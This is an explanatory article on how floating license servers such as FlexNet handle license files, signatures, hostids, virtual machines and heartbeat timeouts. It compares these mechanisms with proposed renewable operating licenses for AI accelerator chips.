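# Floating license servers, dongles and license borrowing in engineering software

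## Floating licenses and the comparison with AI chips

A floating license, also called a concurrent license, is a shared right to run a computer program, not tied to one person or machine. A company buys a certain number of these licenses, and a program on its network, the license server, keeps count of them and lends them temporarily to permitted users. Publishers of expensive engineering software, such as programs for chip design, simulation and computer-aided design, have sold their products this way since the late 1980s. More recently, researchers in AI governance have proposed licenses for accelerators, the data center chips on which companies train and run AI models. An accelerator would stop computing, or slow down, unless someone renewed its license.

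### Ten licenses for fifty engineers

A company may have fifty engineers who all need the same simulation program, but not all at once. An engineer may use it for a week and then spend a month in the test lab. If no more than ten people ever use the program at the same time, and the company buys fifty separate licenses, at least forty will always be idle. The company can instead buy ten floating licenses and install the program on all fifty computers.

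Starting the program checks a license out of the pool, and closing it checks the license back in. If the pool holds ten licenses, the eleventh person to start the program gets an error message and can't use it until a colleague closes theirs, even though the complete program is installed on their computer. In COMSOL's simulation software, the message is "Licensed number of users already reached", with the error number -4. In MATLAB, a mathematical program from MathWorks, it is Licensing Error 4, "Maximum number of simultaneous users for this product reached".

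The license administrator, the employee who looks after the server, routinely has to find out who is using a license. In an example from MathWorks with a pool of two licenses, a status command lists Joe and Jane, their computers and their start times, and nobody else can run MATLAB until one of them quits. The server can also refuse a request while licenses are unused. If a company owns two licenses for a 2022 release of MATLAB and three for a 2021 release, five people can run the older release, but a third person who tries to open the newer one gets error 4.

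A node-locked license works only on one named machine or with one named dongle (a small hardware key that plugs into the computer). Its user does not have to wait for a free license, but it cannot be shared through a pool. It may also need no server. Flexera's *FlexNet Publisher 2023 R2 (11.19.4) License Administration Guide* (2023) distinguishes counted licenses from uncounted ones, which typically allow any number of simultaneous uses on the machine they name, so no server has to count them. Floating licenses always need a server to count the uses across all the computers that share the pool.

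### The parts of a FlexNet system

Many publishers build FlexNet Publisher, long known as FLEXlm, into their products instead of writing their own licensing system. *Welcome to FLEXlm*, GLOBEtrotter Software's user manual for version 7, reported that over 2,000 software vendors used it. In FlexNet's terminology, the publisher is the company that sells the licensed application. The table shows what the publisher supplies and what the customer controls.

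| Part | Who supplies it | Who controls it at the customer's site | What it does |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| License file | The publisher | The administrator stores it, but only the publisher can change its main terms | Names the server machine and, for each licensed function, the version, the expiry date and the number of licenses |
| License server manager (`lmgrd` or `lmadmin`) | FlexNet's owner, directly or through the publisher | The administrator | Receives the first contact from an application and directs it to the right vendor daemon |
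| Vendor daemon | The publisher | The administrator runs it but did not write it | Counts and grants that publisher's licenses |
| Licensed application | The publisher | The engineer who uses it | Requests a license, then opens or refuses to open |
| Options file | The customer's administrator | The administrator | Sets who may use the pool, within the number bought |

Each publisher has its own vendor daemon, a program that runs in the background, so a company that buys from five FlexNet publishers installs five. The license server manager and the vendor daemons together make up the license server. Some publishers replace the license file with trusted storage, an encrypted store on the same machine, but the manager and daemons still divide the work in much the same way.

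If all ten licenses for a simulation program are in use when an eleventh engineer starts it, the program contacts the license server manager to get the location of the vendor daemon. The daemon then checks the license count it keeps in memory and denies the request. GLOBEtrotter Software breaks this exchange into six steps, none of which involves the publisher, so it can take place on a network with no outside connection.

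The options file gives the administrator a lot of control over who gets a license, but it can't increase the number of licenses. Flexera lists commands that bar a user, reserve licenses for a group, cap a group's share or take back an idle license after a set time, all "within the constraints of the license model". If the administrator reserves four of the ten licenses for the crash-safety team, everyone else shares the other six, and the seventh person outside the team is refused a license even if the whole team has gone home. Adding an eleventh license would require editing the license file, which carries a signature that no longer matches if anyone changes the count.

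The customer runs the license server that limits its own use of the software. Its staff choose the machine and send its identifier, or hostid, to the publisher, who ties the license to that identifier. They install the server programs and can start or stop them. They also have full rights over the computer, including its clock and disks. FlexNet writes a detailed usage report only if the administrator enables it in the options file.

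A publisher's technical control over a customer is limited to what it built into the license file and the programs before shipping them. With an ordinary license file, the publisher cannot cut the customer off on demand. If the file has an expiry date, the publisher can let it expire and decline to issue another. FlexNet also allows permanent licenses, and a publisher that has issued one must rely on its contract with the customer.

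### From FLEXlm to FlexNet

FLEXlm's original developer began work on it in February 1988, according to his recollection, reprinted in JTB World's *FLEXlm is now 20 years old* (2008). GLOBEtrotter Software and Highland Software developed it jointly, and GLOBEtrotter acquired Highland's rights in 1994. In March 2000 Macrovision, a copy-protection company, signed a letter of intent to buy GLOBEtrotter for 11.2 million of its own shares, as Hong reported in *Macrovision Buys Globetrotter* (2000). Macrovision was selling the product as FLEXnet Publisher by 2004, according to its announcement in Help Net Security, *Macrovision Equips Leading Software Companies with Strategic Licensing Solutions as IT Spending Rebounds in 2004*. Revenera's *What is FlexLM?* dates the change of name to 2009, but that change was from "FLEXnet" to "FlexNet". In 2008 an affiliate of the private equity firm Thoma Cressey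 Bravo, later Thoma Bravo, agreed to pay about $200 million for Macrovision's software unit, which became Acresso Software and, a year later, Flexera Software. A Canadian pension fund took a majority stake in 2011, and Thoma Bravo agreed to buy a majority back in 2020, according to Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan's *Flexera Agrees to Sell a Majority Interest to Thoma Bravo*. Since 2020 the Flexera division that sells FlexNet has traded as Revenera. The license file has changed much less than the product's name and ownership. In both GLOBEtrotter's manual and Flexera's 2023 guide, a floating license file starts with a line for the server machine, then one for the vendor daemon, then one for each licensed function.

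The main alternatives to FLEXlm are RLM, Sentinel RMS and the license server that Dassault Systèmes wrote for its own design software. RLM is made by Reprise Software, which FLEXlm's original developer founded in 2006. The company says he had been hearing for six years that FLEXlm had become too rigid.

### Operating licenses for AI accelerators

An operating license is a signed permission that an AI chip would need in order to keep computing, valid for a limited time or a limited amount of work. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes a license limited by work as a cryptographic key that unlocks a set number of operations or memory transfers. Once the chip has used them up, it shuts down or runs at reduced capacity until its operator obtains another key. The chip's manufacturer or a regulator might issue the licenses. Because each license expires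 on its own, the issuer doesn't need to send the chip a shutdown command. It can refuse to renew the license, which *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) treats as the practical form of revocation.

The comparison with engineering software comes from the policy literature. In January 2024, *Secure, Governable Chips*, a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, proposed that every high-performance data center AI chip contain a security module able to block the chip if its firmware or license was out of date. The license would be useful, for example, against an owner who had acquired the chip in breach of an export agreement. The report likens the periodically renewed license key to the product licenses that unlock proprietary software, and notes that some commercial hardware already works this way.

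CNAS also warned against relying too heavily on that precedent. Chips from the leading firms already contain many of the security features the proposal needs, but the commercial versions are not usually built to withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access, which an accelerator's owner always has. Later designs try to make physical access less useful to an attacker. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025), for instance, proposes spreading the license check over thousands of separate blocks on the chip.

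The warning was about chip security, but it also applies to license servers, because the customer has the machine that runs the check. The comparison is weaker in that a floating license limits how many people can use the software at once, whereas an accelerator can be switched off without counting its users. An operating license that names one chip and expires on a set date is more like a node-locked license with an end date, or a floating license that an engineer has borrowed to work away from the network for a fixed period. Some publishers that use FlexNet sell a prepaid number of license-days for the customer to draw down, which is roughly comparable to licensing a chip for a set amount of computation.

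Floating licenses and AI chip licenses can both work without a live connection to the issuer. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out that an accelerator could renew its license without an internet connection if someone carried the new one in on a physical drive. Engineering companies have run license servers in much the same way for decades, using a file from the publisher.

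But a software publisher usually has other ways to reach its customer. It knows who bought the ten licenses, and the buyer will probably want support and next year's release. If an eleventh person uses the software, the publisher loses some revenue, which it may recover through an audit or a lawsuit. The issuer of an operating license for AI chips could be dealing with a smuggler or a foreign government, neither of which is likely to admit an auditor, and it could lose control over who trains powerful AI systems. So it is unclear how much of the compliance in engineering software comes from the license check and how much from the contract behind it, and which parts of the software practice would carry over to a chip that its issuer cannot reach.

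## The signed license file and the machine it names

A FlexNet license file is plain text, so the license administrator can open it in any editor. The invented example below gives a company ten floating licenses for a crash simulation program and four for the program that prepares its models. Its signatures are shorter than real ones.

```
SERVER licsrv1 3c52a1f09b7e 27000
VENDOR simco PORT=27010
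FEATURE crash_solver simco 12.0 31-dec-2027 10 ISSUED=05-jan-2026 asset_info="test lab" SIGN="0B7E 41C2 ... 9D30"
INCREMENT mesher simco 12.0 permanent 4 SIGN="00C4 8A1F ... 52E7"
```

### Reading the file line by line

The SERVER line identifies the machine that runs the license server by its network name, `licsrv1`, and its hostid, `3c52a1f09b7e`, which in this case is the address of its network card. The license server manager listens for requests on port 27000. The VENDOR line names the vendor daemon, `simco`, so that the manager can start it. It also gives the daemon a fixed port, which a company needs if there is a firewall between the engineers and the server.

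The FEATURE and INCREMENT lines list what the company bought. Each line gives the licensed function, its vendor daemon, the version, the expiry date and the number of licenses, in that order. As in the MATLAB example, the license also covers older versions but not newer ones. The ten solver licenses stop working after 31 December 2027, while the four mesher licenses never expire.

The vendor daemon reads only the first FEATURE line for each function, whereas every INCREMENT line adds licenses. If the company buys two more mesher licenses, the publisher can send a second INCREMENT line and the pool grows to six. But if the new line is for version 13, the daemon counts those two licenses as a separate pool.

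The publisher can add further terms with uppercase keywords, such as a start date or an allowance of licenses beyond the number bought. Lowercase keywords, such as `asset_info`, are for the customer's own notes and settings. The administrator can change their values, as well as the server's network name, the port numbers and the paths to the vendor daemon and the options file.

The rest has to stay as the publisher sent it. If someone changes the solver count, for example, the program reports error -8, which Flexera says usually means someone has altered the file. Changing the hostid on the SERVER line invalidates both licenses, because the publisher's software uses that hostid to generate each license's signature. For the same reason, the administrator can't move a FEATURE line into a file for another server. With the rival license manager RLM, the customer can also rename the server at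 any time but cannot change its hostid, according to Microchip's *HOST Line*.

The signature does not cover the vendor daemon's name, as Revenera's *Is The Vendor Name included In The License File Signature* confirms, although Flexera's guide lists the name among the fields that nobody may change. A license edited to name a different daemon still passes if both daemons use the same signing keys and settings. Flexera also warns that the signatures of uncounted licenses served from INCREMENT lines are not linked to the server's hostid. If such a line also carries the special hostid `ANY`, which matches every computer, nothing ties the license to a machine. Flexera recommends issuing a counted license with a very large count instead.

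The file is not secret, and the administrator can copy it freely, because a copy can't be used to run a second server on a machine with a different hostid.

### How the signature works

The publisher signs a license using a pair of matching keys. Its software computes the signature from the license terms, the hostid and the private key, which stays with the publisher. The vendor daemon and the application contain the public key, so they can check that the signature matches the terms but can't produce a signature for different terms. This works as long as nobody steals the private key or calculates it from the public one.

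Early license managers relied on secrets that the customer also had. Reprise Software's *digitally signing licenses using public key technology* describes how publishers customized a common algorithm with secret numbers called seeds. Hackers could extract the seeds and build tools to generate counterfeit licenses that the publisher's unmodified program would accept.

According to Revenera's *Certificate license signatures in FlexNet Publisher*, FlexNet's old license signatures relied on a secret shared by the signer and the checker and were 12 or 20 characters long. The public-key signatures that replaced them have 60, 84 or 120 characters and use ECDSA, a standard algorithm based on elliptic curves. Thales's competing Sentinel RMS uses RSA-2048 signatures for version 18 licenses and later, according to *Secure Licensing with Sentinel RMS*.

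Replacing a signature method takes years, because customers keep using old programs. Some FlexNet files carry two signatures, marked SIGN and SIGN2. Revenera's *sign2 and its future with fnp tolkit* explains that in these files SIGN holds the older form of ECDSA signature and SIGN2 holds the improved one. Some installed applications check for SIGN2 and would stop working without it, so Flexera has promised to support it until further notice.

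### The order of the checks

FlexNet includes a tool, `lmlicvalidator`, that tests a license file against a running server before the administrator installs it. frankson, in *lmlicvalidator on valid license gives error when vendor daemon is down*, a post on the product's user forum, reproduced the output of a test from March 2025. The checks came in this order:

1. The tool examined the file on the administrator's computer. Revenera's *lmlicvalidator* lists the checks at this stage, which include the file's extension, its encoding and a size limit of 1 MB.
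2. The tool contacted the license server manager and confirmed that it was running.
3. The server checked the SERVER and VENDOR lines.
4. The tool tried to pass the file to the vendor daemon, which checks the licenses themselves.

The fourth step failed because the user had started the server with a valid file that contained no licenses, planning to load some later. The vendor daemon found nothing to serve and shut down. The user called this a bug, but a Flexera employee replied that it was expected behavior. The manager can't replace the daemon, which has the publisher's keys.

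A server probably starts up in much the same order, because the manager has to read the VENDOR line before it can start the daemon. The server's log shows where a file failed. "Wrong hostid, exiting" means that the file belongs to another machine, and "BAD CODE" followed by a function's name points to a bad signature. When an engineer starts the application, it compares the license terms with the signature again, according to Revenera's *FlexNet Publisher Versions for Cross-Version Signature Support*.

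A valid signature shows that someone with the publisher's private key approved these terms for this hostid, and that nobody has changed them since. It doesn't show that the program checking it is the one the publisher shipped. The vendor daemon and the application both run on the customer's computers, and anyone who can alter them can make them accept a bad signature. Revenera acknowledges several known cases of altered applications that accepted forged licenses. A longer key doesn't help, because the attacker doesn't need to break the signature. An operating license for an AI accelerator could use the same kind of signature, but the chip would have to run the check in circuits or firmware that its owner can't modify.

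The program also needs today's date and the identity of the machine, which the signature can't supply. It reads the date from the computer's clock and the hostid from the hardware or the operating system, all of which the customer controls.

### How easily a hostid can change

The publisher chooses which kind of hostid to accept. It wants an identifier that the customer can't copy to a second machine, while the administrator wants one that stays the same after ordinary repairs.

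| Hostid | Can the customer change or copy it? | What disturbs it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Network-card address | Often easily, through a software setting | A new card, or removal of a docking station or adapter |
| Disk serial number on Windows | Yes, with a utility or a complete disk copy | Reformatting or replacing the disk |
| Virtual-machine identifier (UUID) | Yes, through the virtual machine's configuration | Cloning, on some systems |
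| TPM, a security chip in the computer | Difficult, because the chip keeps its secret keys inside | Replacing the motherboard, or switching the TPM off |
| Dongle | Difficult to copy, easy to move | Loss or failure of the dongle |

Network-card addresses cause trouble even for honest customers. Flexera notes that a laptop in a docking station may report the dock's address, which disappears when the user unplugs the laptop. VPN software can create a new address each time it starts. A server may therefore have several addresses, and the administrator has to send the publisher one that will last.

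A TPM is much harder to imitate, but FlexNet supports it only on Windows and only for identifying the license server. The machine also needs version 2.0 of the chip and an extra FlexNet service. A publisher can instead combine several ordinary identifiers into a composite hostid, which FlexNet converts into a 12-byte value that can't be turned back into the originals. A customer would then have to imitate every identifier, but a change to any of them can invalidate the license. Revenera's current *FlexNet Publisher License Administration Guide* lists a ready-made composite for Windows and Linux.

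All of these identifiers reach the license check through software. An attacker who can alter the program that reads a TPM or a dongle can make it return the expected value even when the hardware is absent.

### Virtual machines and cloud servers

A virtual machine is a computer simulated in software, and its disk and settings are ordinary files. Companies like to run license servers on virtual machines because they can move the server to new hardware without reinstalling it. But copying those files might produce a second license server with another ten solver licenses.

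In PTC Community's *license server on a virtual* (2014), a discussion among users of PTC's design software, an administrator at the vehicle-parts maker Meritor wrote that the company had stayed with physical license servers. Another participant explained that each new virtual server gets a unique network address, but that VMware, a virtualization product, lets the administrator set one. An administrator can use that setting to keep a legitimate license working after a move, but someone could also use it to give a copied server the original's address.

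Revenera's *Binding Solutions in a Virtual Environment* lists three ways for publishers using FlexNet to tie a license file to a virtual server: by the server's UUID, by its network address, or by a dongle that the physical host makes available to it. The UUID is a long identifier that the virtualization software assigns. Revenera's *Using the UUID Hostid* describes moving a server whose license is tied to its UUID by copying the machine's image to the new host. The license continues to work there without a new file from the publisher.

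Publishers can also refuse virtual machines altogether. *Special Host ID Types*, from the power-grid equipment maker SEL, describes prefixes that restrict a hostid to physical machines or to particular virtualization products. An older FlexNet method called bare-metal binding tied a virtual license server to the physical computer it ran on.

Revenera's *How are VM cloning or snapshots mitigated to prevent license leakage* describes a harder case, on a network with no internet connection. A customer installs a related Flexera license server on a virtual machine, loads it with licenses and saves a snapshot, a complete copy of the machine at that moment. Once users have consumed all the licenses, the customer restores the snapshot. Revenera says the license breaks if the UUID changes, but otherwise the restored server still has a valid license. It adds that with FlexNet Publisher the UUID does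 not change on VMware, and that the company is still working on the problem.

Some virtualization products provide a Generation ID, a value that changes when someone restores or clones a machine, so a publisher can use it to detect a restored snapshot. In file-based licensing, however, Revenera's *Hostids to Support Virtualization Policy* limits the Generation ID to Windows virtual machines, and the publisher can't use it as an ordinary hostid. An accelerator licensed for a fixed amount of computation would have a similar weakness if its owner could restore an earlier state of the memory that records how much it has used.

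Cloud servers' identifiers, by contrast, can change too often. Customers pay by the hour and shut machines down when they don't need them. They also have no access to the physical hardware, which rules out bare-metal binding. Revenera's *Licensing Challenges in a Cloud Environment* calls for an identifier that is unique within the cloud, stays the same through restarts and moves, is hard for the user to change, and does not work outside the cloud.

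For Amazon's cloud, FlexNet accepts the identifier of an individual virtual machine, which survives a reboot but disappears if the machine crashes or the customer terminates it. It also accepts an Elastic IP address, a fixed internet address that the customer can assign to any of its running machines. If the license server crashes, the administrator can get the license working again by copying the server to another machine and reassigning the address. This makes recovery easy, but Revenera wants an identifier that users can't easily change.

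### Trusted storage

Trusted storage is FlexNet's encrypted alternative to a license file. When FlexNet's components create it, they collect several identifiers from the machine and lock the store to them, so the administrator doesn't have to look up a hostid and send it in. The store holds fulfillment records, which contain the same kind of FEATURE and INCREMENT lines as a license file.

To activate a license, a utility on the license server sends a request to the publisher's activation server. The activation server replies with a fulfillment record, which the utility writes to trusted storage. The vendor daemon can then lend the licenses as usual. A return transaction removes the record and gives the licenses back to the publisher. To upgrade, the customer returns the old license and activates the new one.

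A repair transaction restores a store that FlexNet no longer treats as trusted, for example because the machine's identifiers have changed. The publisher can limit the number of repairs, and one FlexNet error message reads "No repair count left".

On a virtual machine the matching is strict. Revenera's *Binding in a Virtual Environment* calls the network address, the UUID and, where available, the Generation ID "deal breakers", meaning that FlexNet stops trusting the store if any of them changes. Flexera advises administrators to save a record of the UUID at activation. If the store breaks, they can request a repair or set the UUID back to its old value and restart the machine. The second remedy works without the publisher because the customer can choose the UUID.

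These transactions normally take place over a network, but Flexera notes that the messages can be sent by other means. On a closed network, an administrator could save the request to a file, carry it to a computer with internet access and bring the reply back on a USB stick. Since version 11.14.0, a single request and reply can cover any number of activations, returns and repairs.

The publisher can be less sure of a return than of an activation. The return message shows that the utility removed the record from the store, but not whether the customer kept an earlier copy of the entire machine. If the customer restores that copy and none of the identifiers change, the returned licenses may work again. The publisher has a chance to notice the duplicate only if the server contacts it again.

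### When the license server's hardware dies

Suppose the motherboard of `licsrv1` and its built-in network card fail. The company has a backup of the license file, but the replacement machine has a different hostid, so the server won't accept the file. Until that is fixed, no engineer can check out a license.

The administrator runs a utility called `lmhostid` on the new machine and sends the result to the publisher, which signs a new file. The company may have to wait for the publisher's office to open. To shorten the wait, a publisher could issue a temporary file with the hostid `ANY` and an expiry date a few days away, accepting the risk that the customer will copy it. Some companies buy a file that names three servers, so work can continue if one fails.

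The new file does not cancel the old one. If someone repairs the old machine, the old file will still match it, and the company could run twenty solver licenses there until the end of 2027 and eight mesher licenses indefinitely. FlexNet's SUPERSEDE keyword makes earlier licenses for the same function ineffective, but only on a server where the administrator installs the new file. The publisher can ask the customer to confirm in writing that the old machine is out of service, and rely on the contract if that is untrue.

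With trusted storage, a planned move to a new server can be fully automatic, because the old server returns its licenses and the new one activates them. If the old server has died, it can't return its licenses, and the publisher has to decide whether to issue a second set on the customer's word that the first is gone.

Recovery is faster if the hostid can move to the new machine. The administrator can move the old server's dongle, or its network card if the card is a separate part, which also takes the license away from the old machine. A copied virtual machine is just as convenient, but the original may still be able to run.

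## Checkout, heartbeats and loss of the server

A license server has to keep an accurate count of the licenses in use even when engineers' computers crash, go to sleep or drop off the network. When an engineer closes the crash-simulation solver, the program returns its license. If the computer stops responding instead, the server can't detect whether the engineer is still working, so it has to wait before lending the license to someone else. If the application can't reach the server, it should keep running for a while, because the fault may last only a minute, but it can't run indefinitely without a license.

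### From checkout to check-in

When an engineer starts the crash solver, the FlexNet code inside it finds the license server's address in the license file and queries the license server manager for the location of the vendor daemon, `simco`. As GLOBEtrotter's *FLEXlm End User Manual* describes, the code then opens a second connection, directly to the daemon, and requests a `crash_solver` license. If the daemon grants one, the code lets the solver run.

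On Windows, the application waits three seconds by default for the server to answer its first call. Revenera lets publishers lengthen such waits for slow networks, but warns that a long wait makes the application sluggish when the network is bad.

The server's log records the grant as OUT, with the engineer's user name and computer, and the check-in as IN. The connection to the vendor daemon stays open until check-in. If the solver crashes but the computer keeps running, the operating system closes the connection and the daemon can free the license at once. *E.2 FLEXnet license server operation*, part of the 2016 guide to the simulation program Abaqus, says that licenses normally return immediately when a job ends abnormally. But a computer that has lost power or been unplugged from the network can't close the connection, and the daemon receives nothing more from it.

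### Heartbeats and the two clocks

To detect this kind of silence, the application and the vendor daemon exchange heartbeats for as long as the license is out. Licenses borrowed for offline use don't need them. The settings below, listed with Revenera's defaults, control the heartbeats and what happens when they stop.

| Setting | What it controls | Default | Who sets it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
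| `LM_A_CHECK_INTERVAL` | Time between heartbeats | 120 seconds (minimum 30) | The publisher, in the application |
| `LM_A_RETRY_COUNT` | Number of attempts to reconnect | 5 | The publisher, in the application |
| `LM_A_RETRY_INTERVAL` | Time between those attempts | 60 seconds (minimum 30) | The publisher, in the application |
| `LM_A_TCP_TIMEOUT` | How long the server keeps a license checked out after losing contact with the application | 7,200 seconds (2 hours) | The publisher, in the application |
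| `ls_minimum_user_timeout` | The shortest idle timeout that the administrator can choose | 900 seconds (15 minutes) | The publisher, in the vendor daemon |
| `TIMEOUT` | How long an idle application can keep its license | Off | The administrator, in the options file |

With the default settings, the application may take up to four minutes to recognize that a heartbeat has failed. It then tries to reconnect once a minute for five minutes, giving up after roughly seven to nine minutes in total.

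The publisher chooses what happens next. In a code example Revenera took from the version 11.6.1 manual, the program passes control to an "exit handler" after the last failed attempt. The default handler closes the program. A publisher can substitute one that saves the engineer's work first, or one that leaves the program open with some functions disabled.

Publishers can't make an application detect the loss of the server as quickly as they like. In a FlexNet forum post, *Timeout when communication to license server is lost*, Daniel (2008) described a test with heartbeats every 20 seconds and a single retry after 10 seconds. The application should have given up within about 20 seconds, but it took 3 minutes and 40 seconds. Another user explained that FlexNet ignores heartbeat intervals under 30 seconds and keeps the 120-second default.

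The server waits much longer, by default keeping a license checked out for two hours after the vendor daemon loses contact with the application. The publisher sets this timeout in the application, but the setting sometimes has no effect. Revenera's *java api getservertimeout is not working as expected* describes publishers who set a 20-minute timeout through FlexNet's Java interface and still got two hours because they had left an obsolete borrowing option switched on.

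In *Network connection issues* (2009), a thread on the FlexNet forum, a developer asked in 2015 why the default was as high as two hours. Another user repeated the question in 2017, and neither got an answer. FlexNet's developers may have adopted the figure from operating systems, which usually wait two hours before checking whether an idle network connection is still alive.

The license server manager and the vendor daemon also exchange heartbeats, with a limit of 300 seconds. If the server machine sleeps for longer than that, the daemon may detect that the manager's heartbeat is overdue when the machine wakes, and shut down. Revenera therefore advises administrators never to let a license server sleep.

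When a vendor daemon stops, every user loses their license, but the applications don't stop immediately. According to the *FLEXlm End User Manual*, the applications normally get their licenses back once the manager has restarted the daemon. The daemon keeps its count of licenses in memory, so after a restart it must rebuild the count from the applications that reconnect. If all ten solver licenses were in use, an eleventh engineer who starts the program just after the restart could get one before an existing user reconnects.

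### Taking back idle licenses

An engineer may also leave the solver open over lunch while a colleague waits for a license. The administrator can add a line such as `TIMEOUT crash_solver 3600` to the options file to free a license after an hour of inactivity. According to *TIMEOUT* in Revenera's 2023 administration guide, this works only if the publisher has enabled it in the application. The 2026 edition still lists the option.

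The server can't detect whether anyone is using the keyboard, so the application has to mark itself as idle and stop sending heartbeats when it has been inactive. The vendor daemon waits for the time set in the options file and then takes the license back. npenneti (2024) asked on the FlexNet forum, in *InActive Client's License Reclaim*, whether the application then closes or stays open without a license, and was told that the application's developer decides.

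The publisher also sets a minimum idle timeout. If the administrator asks for five minutes and the publisher has kept the default minimum of 900 seconds, the server waits 15 minutes. A shorter limit could take a license away from someone who had only stepped out of the room. Some publishers have set much higher minimums. IBM built a two-hour idle timeout into the licensing of its Rational development tools, and administrators could only lengthen it. For later versions of the Windows server, IBM issued a patch that reduced the timeout to 30 minutes.

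An application can also mark itself as idle by mistake. In MathWorks' *Why does MATLAB timeout while running long calculation in "nodesktop" mode?* (2019), a user was running a long regression without MATLAB's graphical interface. According to the log, the server issued a license at 13:23 and took licenses back from an "idle session" at 01:20 the next morning, while the calculation was still running. MathWorks traced this to a bug in release R2017a and fixed it in the next release.

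The vendor daemon cannot distinguish an idle application from a disconnected one, because neither sends heartbeats. An idle timeout can therefore also recover licenses from computers that have crashed. Autodesk's *About Network License Timeout*, written for its 2016 products, warns that without a timeout, a crash or power failure can leave a license assigned to the engineer's computer. In an example from Revenera, the publisher's minimum is 4 minutes, the administrator's `TIMEOUT` is 8 minutes and the application's timeout is 12 minutes. With these settings, the server frees the license 8 or 9 minutes after a disconnection.

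Administrators have had mixed results with timeout settings. In WilMoe's forum thread *When license server will free license again after lost contact to client?*, another user reported that `TIMEOUT` had made no difference to disconnected computers. That user instead set `LM_A_TCP_TIMEOUT` to 180 seconds as an environment variable on the server, which seemed to work, although Revenera describes it as a setting in the application. Which setting works may depend on whether the publisher built the vendor daemon so that `TIMEOUT` always takes priority.

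### How one engineer ends up with two licenses

A network fault can also make the server count the same engineer twice. Revenera gives a procedure for reproducing the problem with an application and a license server on separate machines:

1. Check out a license, and use the status command `lmstat` to confirm that the server shows one in use.
2. Unplug the application's network cable and wait for at least one heartbeat, normally two minutes.
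3. Plug the cable back in. The server's log shows a second checkout, and `lmstat` now shows two licenses in use.
4. Close the application. The server checks in only one license, and the other is still out an hour later.

When the heartbeat fails, the application abandons its connection. Once the network is back, the application reconnects and requests a license again. The vendor daemon treats the new connection as a new user and grants another license. The application keeps no record of the old license, so it never returns that license. If the application held several licenses before the fault, they all stay checked out.

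When the server keeps a license checked out after a connection drops, the customer is hurt rather than the publisher, because the customer has fewer licenses available than it paid for. An engineer on an unreliable wireless network can tie up several licenses. The number depends on how many times the connection has dropped and come back, according to an undated support article from Ansys, which publishes the optical design software Lumerical. Ansys calls a leftover license "abandoned", or "stuck" if the server never releases it.

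It is unclear how long the extra license normally stays out. Revenera says it "lingers forever", but its test lasts only an hour, half the default timeout. The developer who asked about the two-hour default said the old license became available again after two hours. Ansys says the server releases licenses after two to three hours without a heartbeat, but it has a separate procedure for licenses that remain stuck, so both probably happen.

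If the pool is full, the engineer may not get a second license. The first post in that 2009 thread describes a network fault of about a minute, after which the application couldn't use its license until the server's 15-minute timeout had passed. The developer's customers ran batches that took 10 to 12 hours, and a batch didn't recover by itself after a failed heartbeat.

An administrator can free a stuck license with the `lmremove` command. According to Revenera's *lmremove (in License File–Based Licensing)*, from the 2024 guide, an application that is still active will check the license out again shortly afterwards. The newer license server manager, `lmadmin`, disables the command by default because removing someone's license is disruptive. The Abaqus guidance is to stop an analysis job itself rather than use `lmremove` on its licenses.

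Revenera's first workaround is for the publisher to shorten the server's timeout, using this formula:

**server timeout = 2 × check interval + number of retries × retry interval + 1 minute**

With a check interval of 30 seconds and two retries 30 seconds apart, the result is 60 + 60 + 60 seconds, or 3 minutes. With FlexNet's default heartbeat settings, it is 240 + 300 + 60 seconds, or 10 minutes. The 2015 developer was considering 7 minutes for the default settings. That leaves no margin if the application is slow to notice the fault, because its last attempt to reconnect could come two minutes after the server freed the license.

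Revenera acknowledges that the shorter timeout doesn't completely solve the problem. With the 3-minute settings, the application last tries to reconnect after about two minutes, when the server still has the old license checked out. The shorter timeout should help more with applications that keep trying for longer, because the server will have freed the old license by the time they reconnect.

With the shorter timeout, an application that regains the network after more than three minutes has to check out its licenses again, even if its old connection still works. If a colleague has taken the last license in the meantime, the engineer has to wait. The timeout setting is in the application, so the publisher has to update the program on every engineer's computer.

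The administrator can try a different workaround without the publisher's help by changing how the server's operating system tests silent connections. In Revenera's example, the system waits 10 minutes and then sends three test messages a minute apart before it treats the connection as broken. The change affects every program on the machine, so Revenera suggests it only if the license server is the one important program running there.

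Flexera fixed this fault in November 2021 by adding a setting, `ls_server_override_client_tcp_timeout`, which its *FlexNet Publisher 2021 (11.18.3) Release Notes* (2021) lists as an enhancement. The setting controls how long the server waits after an application's last heartbeat before it checks in all of that application's licenses, and it overrides the value in the application. The publisher no longer has to update the engineers' programs, but it must choose a value and build a new vendor daemon. A customer whose publisher hasn't done this may still have the fault, even with a newer license server manager.

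Revenera's example uses 300 seconds, half of what the company's formula gives for the default heartbeat settings. If a publisher copied that value and changed nothing else, the server would free licenses several minutes before the application stopped trying to reconnect.

Other license managers use much shorter timeouts. Thales' *Loss of Connection With a Network License* says its Sentinel system frees a disconnected license after three minutes, with nothing for the publisher or the customer to configure.

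### Who gives up first

WilMoe, whose company publishes an application that uses FlexNet, asked how a publisher can be sure that the server won't free a license while someone is still using it. Two people can work on one license if the server times out before the application does, while a license sits unused if the application times out first.

By default, a FlexNet application gives up after at most about nine minutes, well before the server, which waits two hours. Even the shortest idle timeout an administrator can normally set is longer, at 15 minutes. But a publisher can change any of these numbers, and nothing in the settings themselves ensures that the server waits longer than the application.

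The timeline below shows three combinations of settings. In each, all ten solver licenses are in use and a colleague is waiting for one when an engineer's cable comes out at 9:00.

| Time | FlexNet defaults | Default application, server waits 10 minutes | Application runs for 60 minutes, server waits 5 minutes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 9:00 | The cable comes out | The cable comes out | The cable comes out |
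| 9:05 | The application is trying to reconnect | The application is trying to reconnect | The server frees the license and the colleague takes it. Eleven people are working |
| 9:09 | The application closes. Nine people are working | The application closes. Nine people are working | Eleven people are working |
| 9:10 | The server still counts ten licenses in use and refuses the colleague | The server frees the license and the colleague takes it | Eleven people are working |
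| 10:00 | The colleague is still waiting | Ten people are working | The disconnected application stops. Ten people are working |
| 11:00 | The server frees the license and the colleague takes it | Ten people are working | Ten people are working |

The default settings waste a license for almost two hours. The settings in the last column let the company exceed its license limit by one user for 55 minutes. A customer could do this on purpose by unplugging computers, but would gain little.

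The 10-minute server timeout avoids both problems, but the solver still shuts down after nine minutes without a connection, and the engineer may lose a morning's work. To survive an hour-long network fault, the application would have to keep running for an hour without reaching the server. The server would then have to wait more than an hour before reissuing the license, to avoid lending it twice, and it would wait just as long if a laptop's battery had died. So the longer the application can run without the server, the longer a crashed computer can tie up a license.

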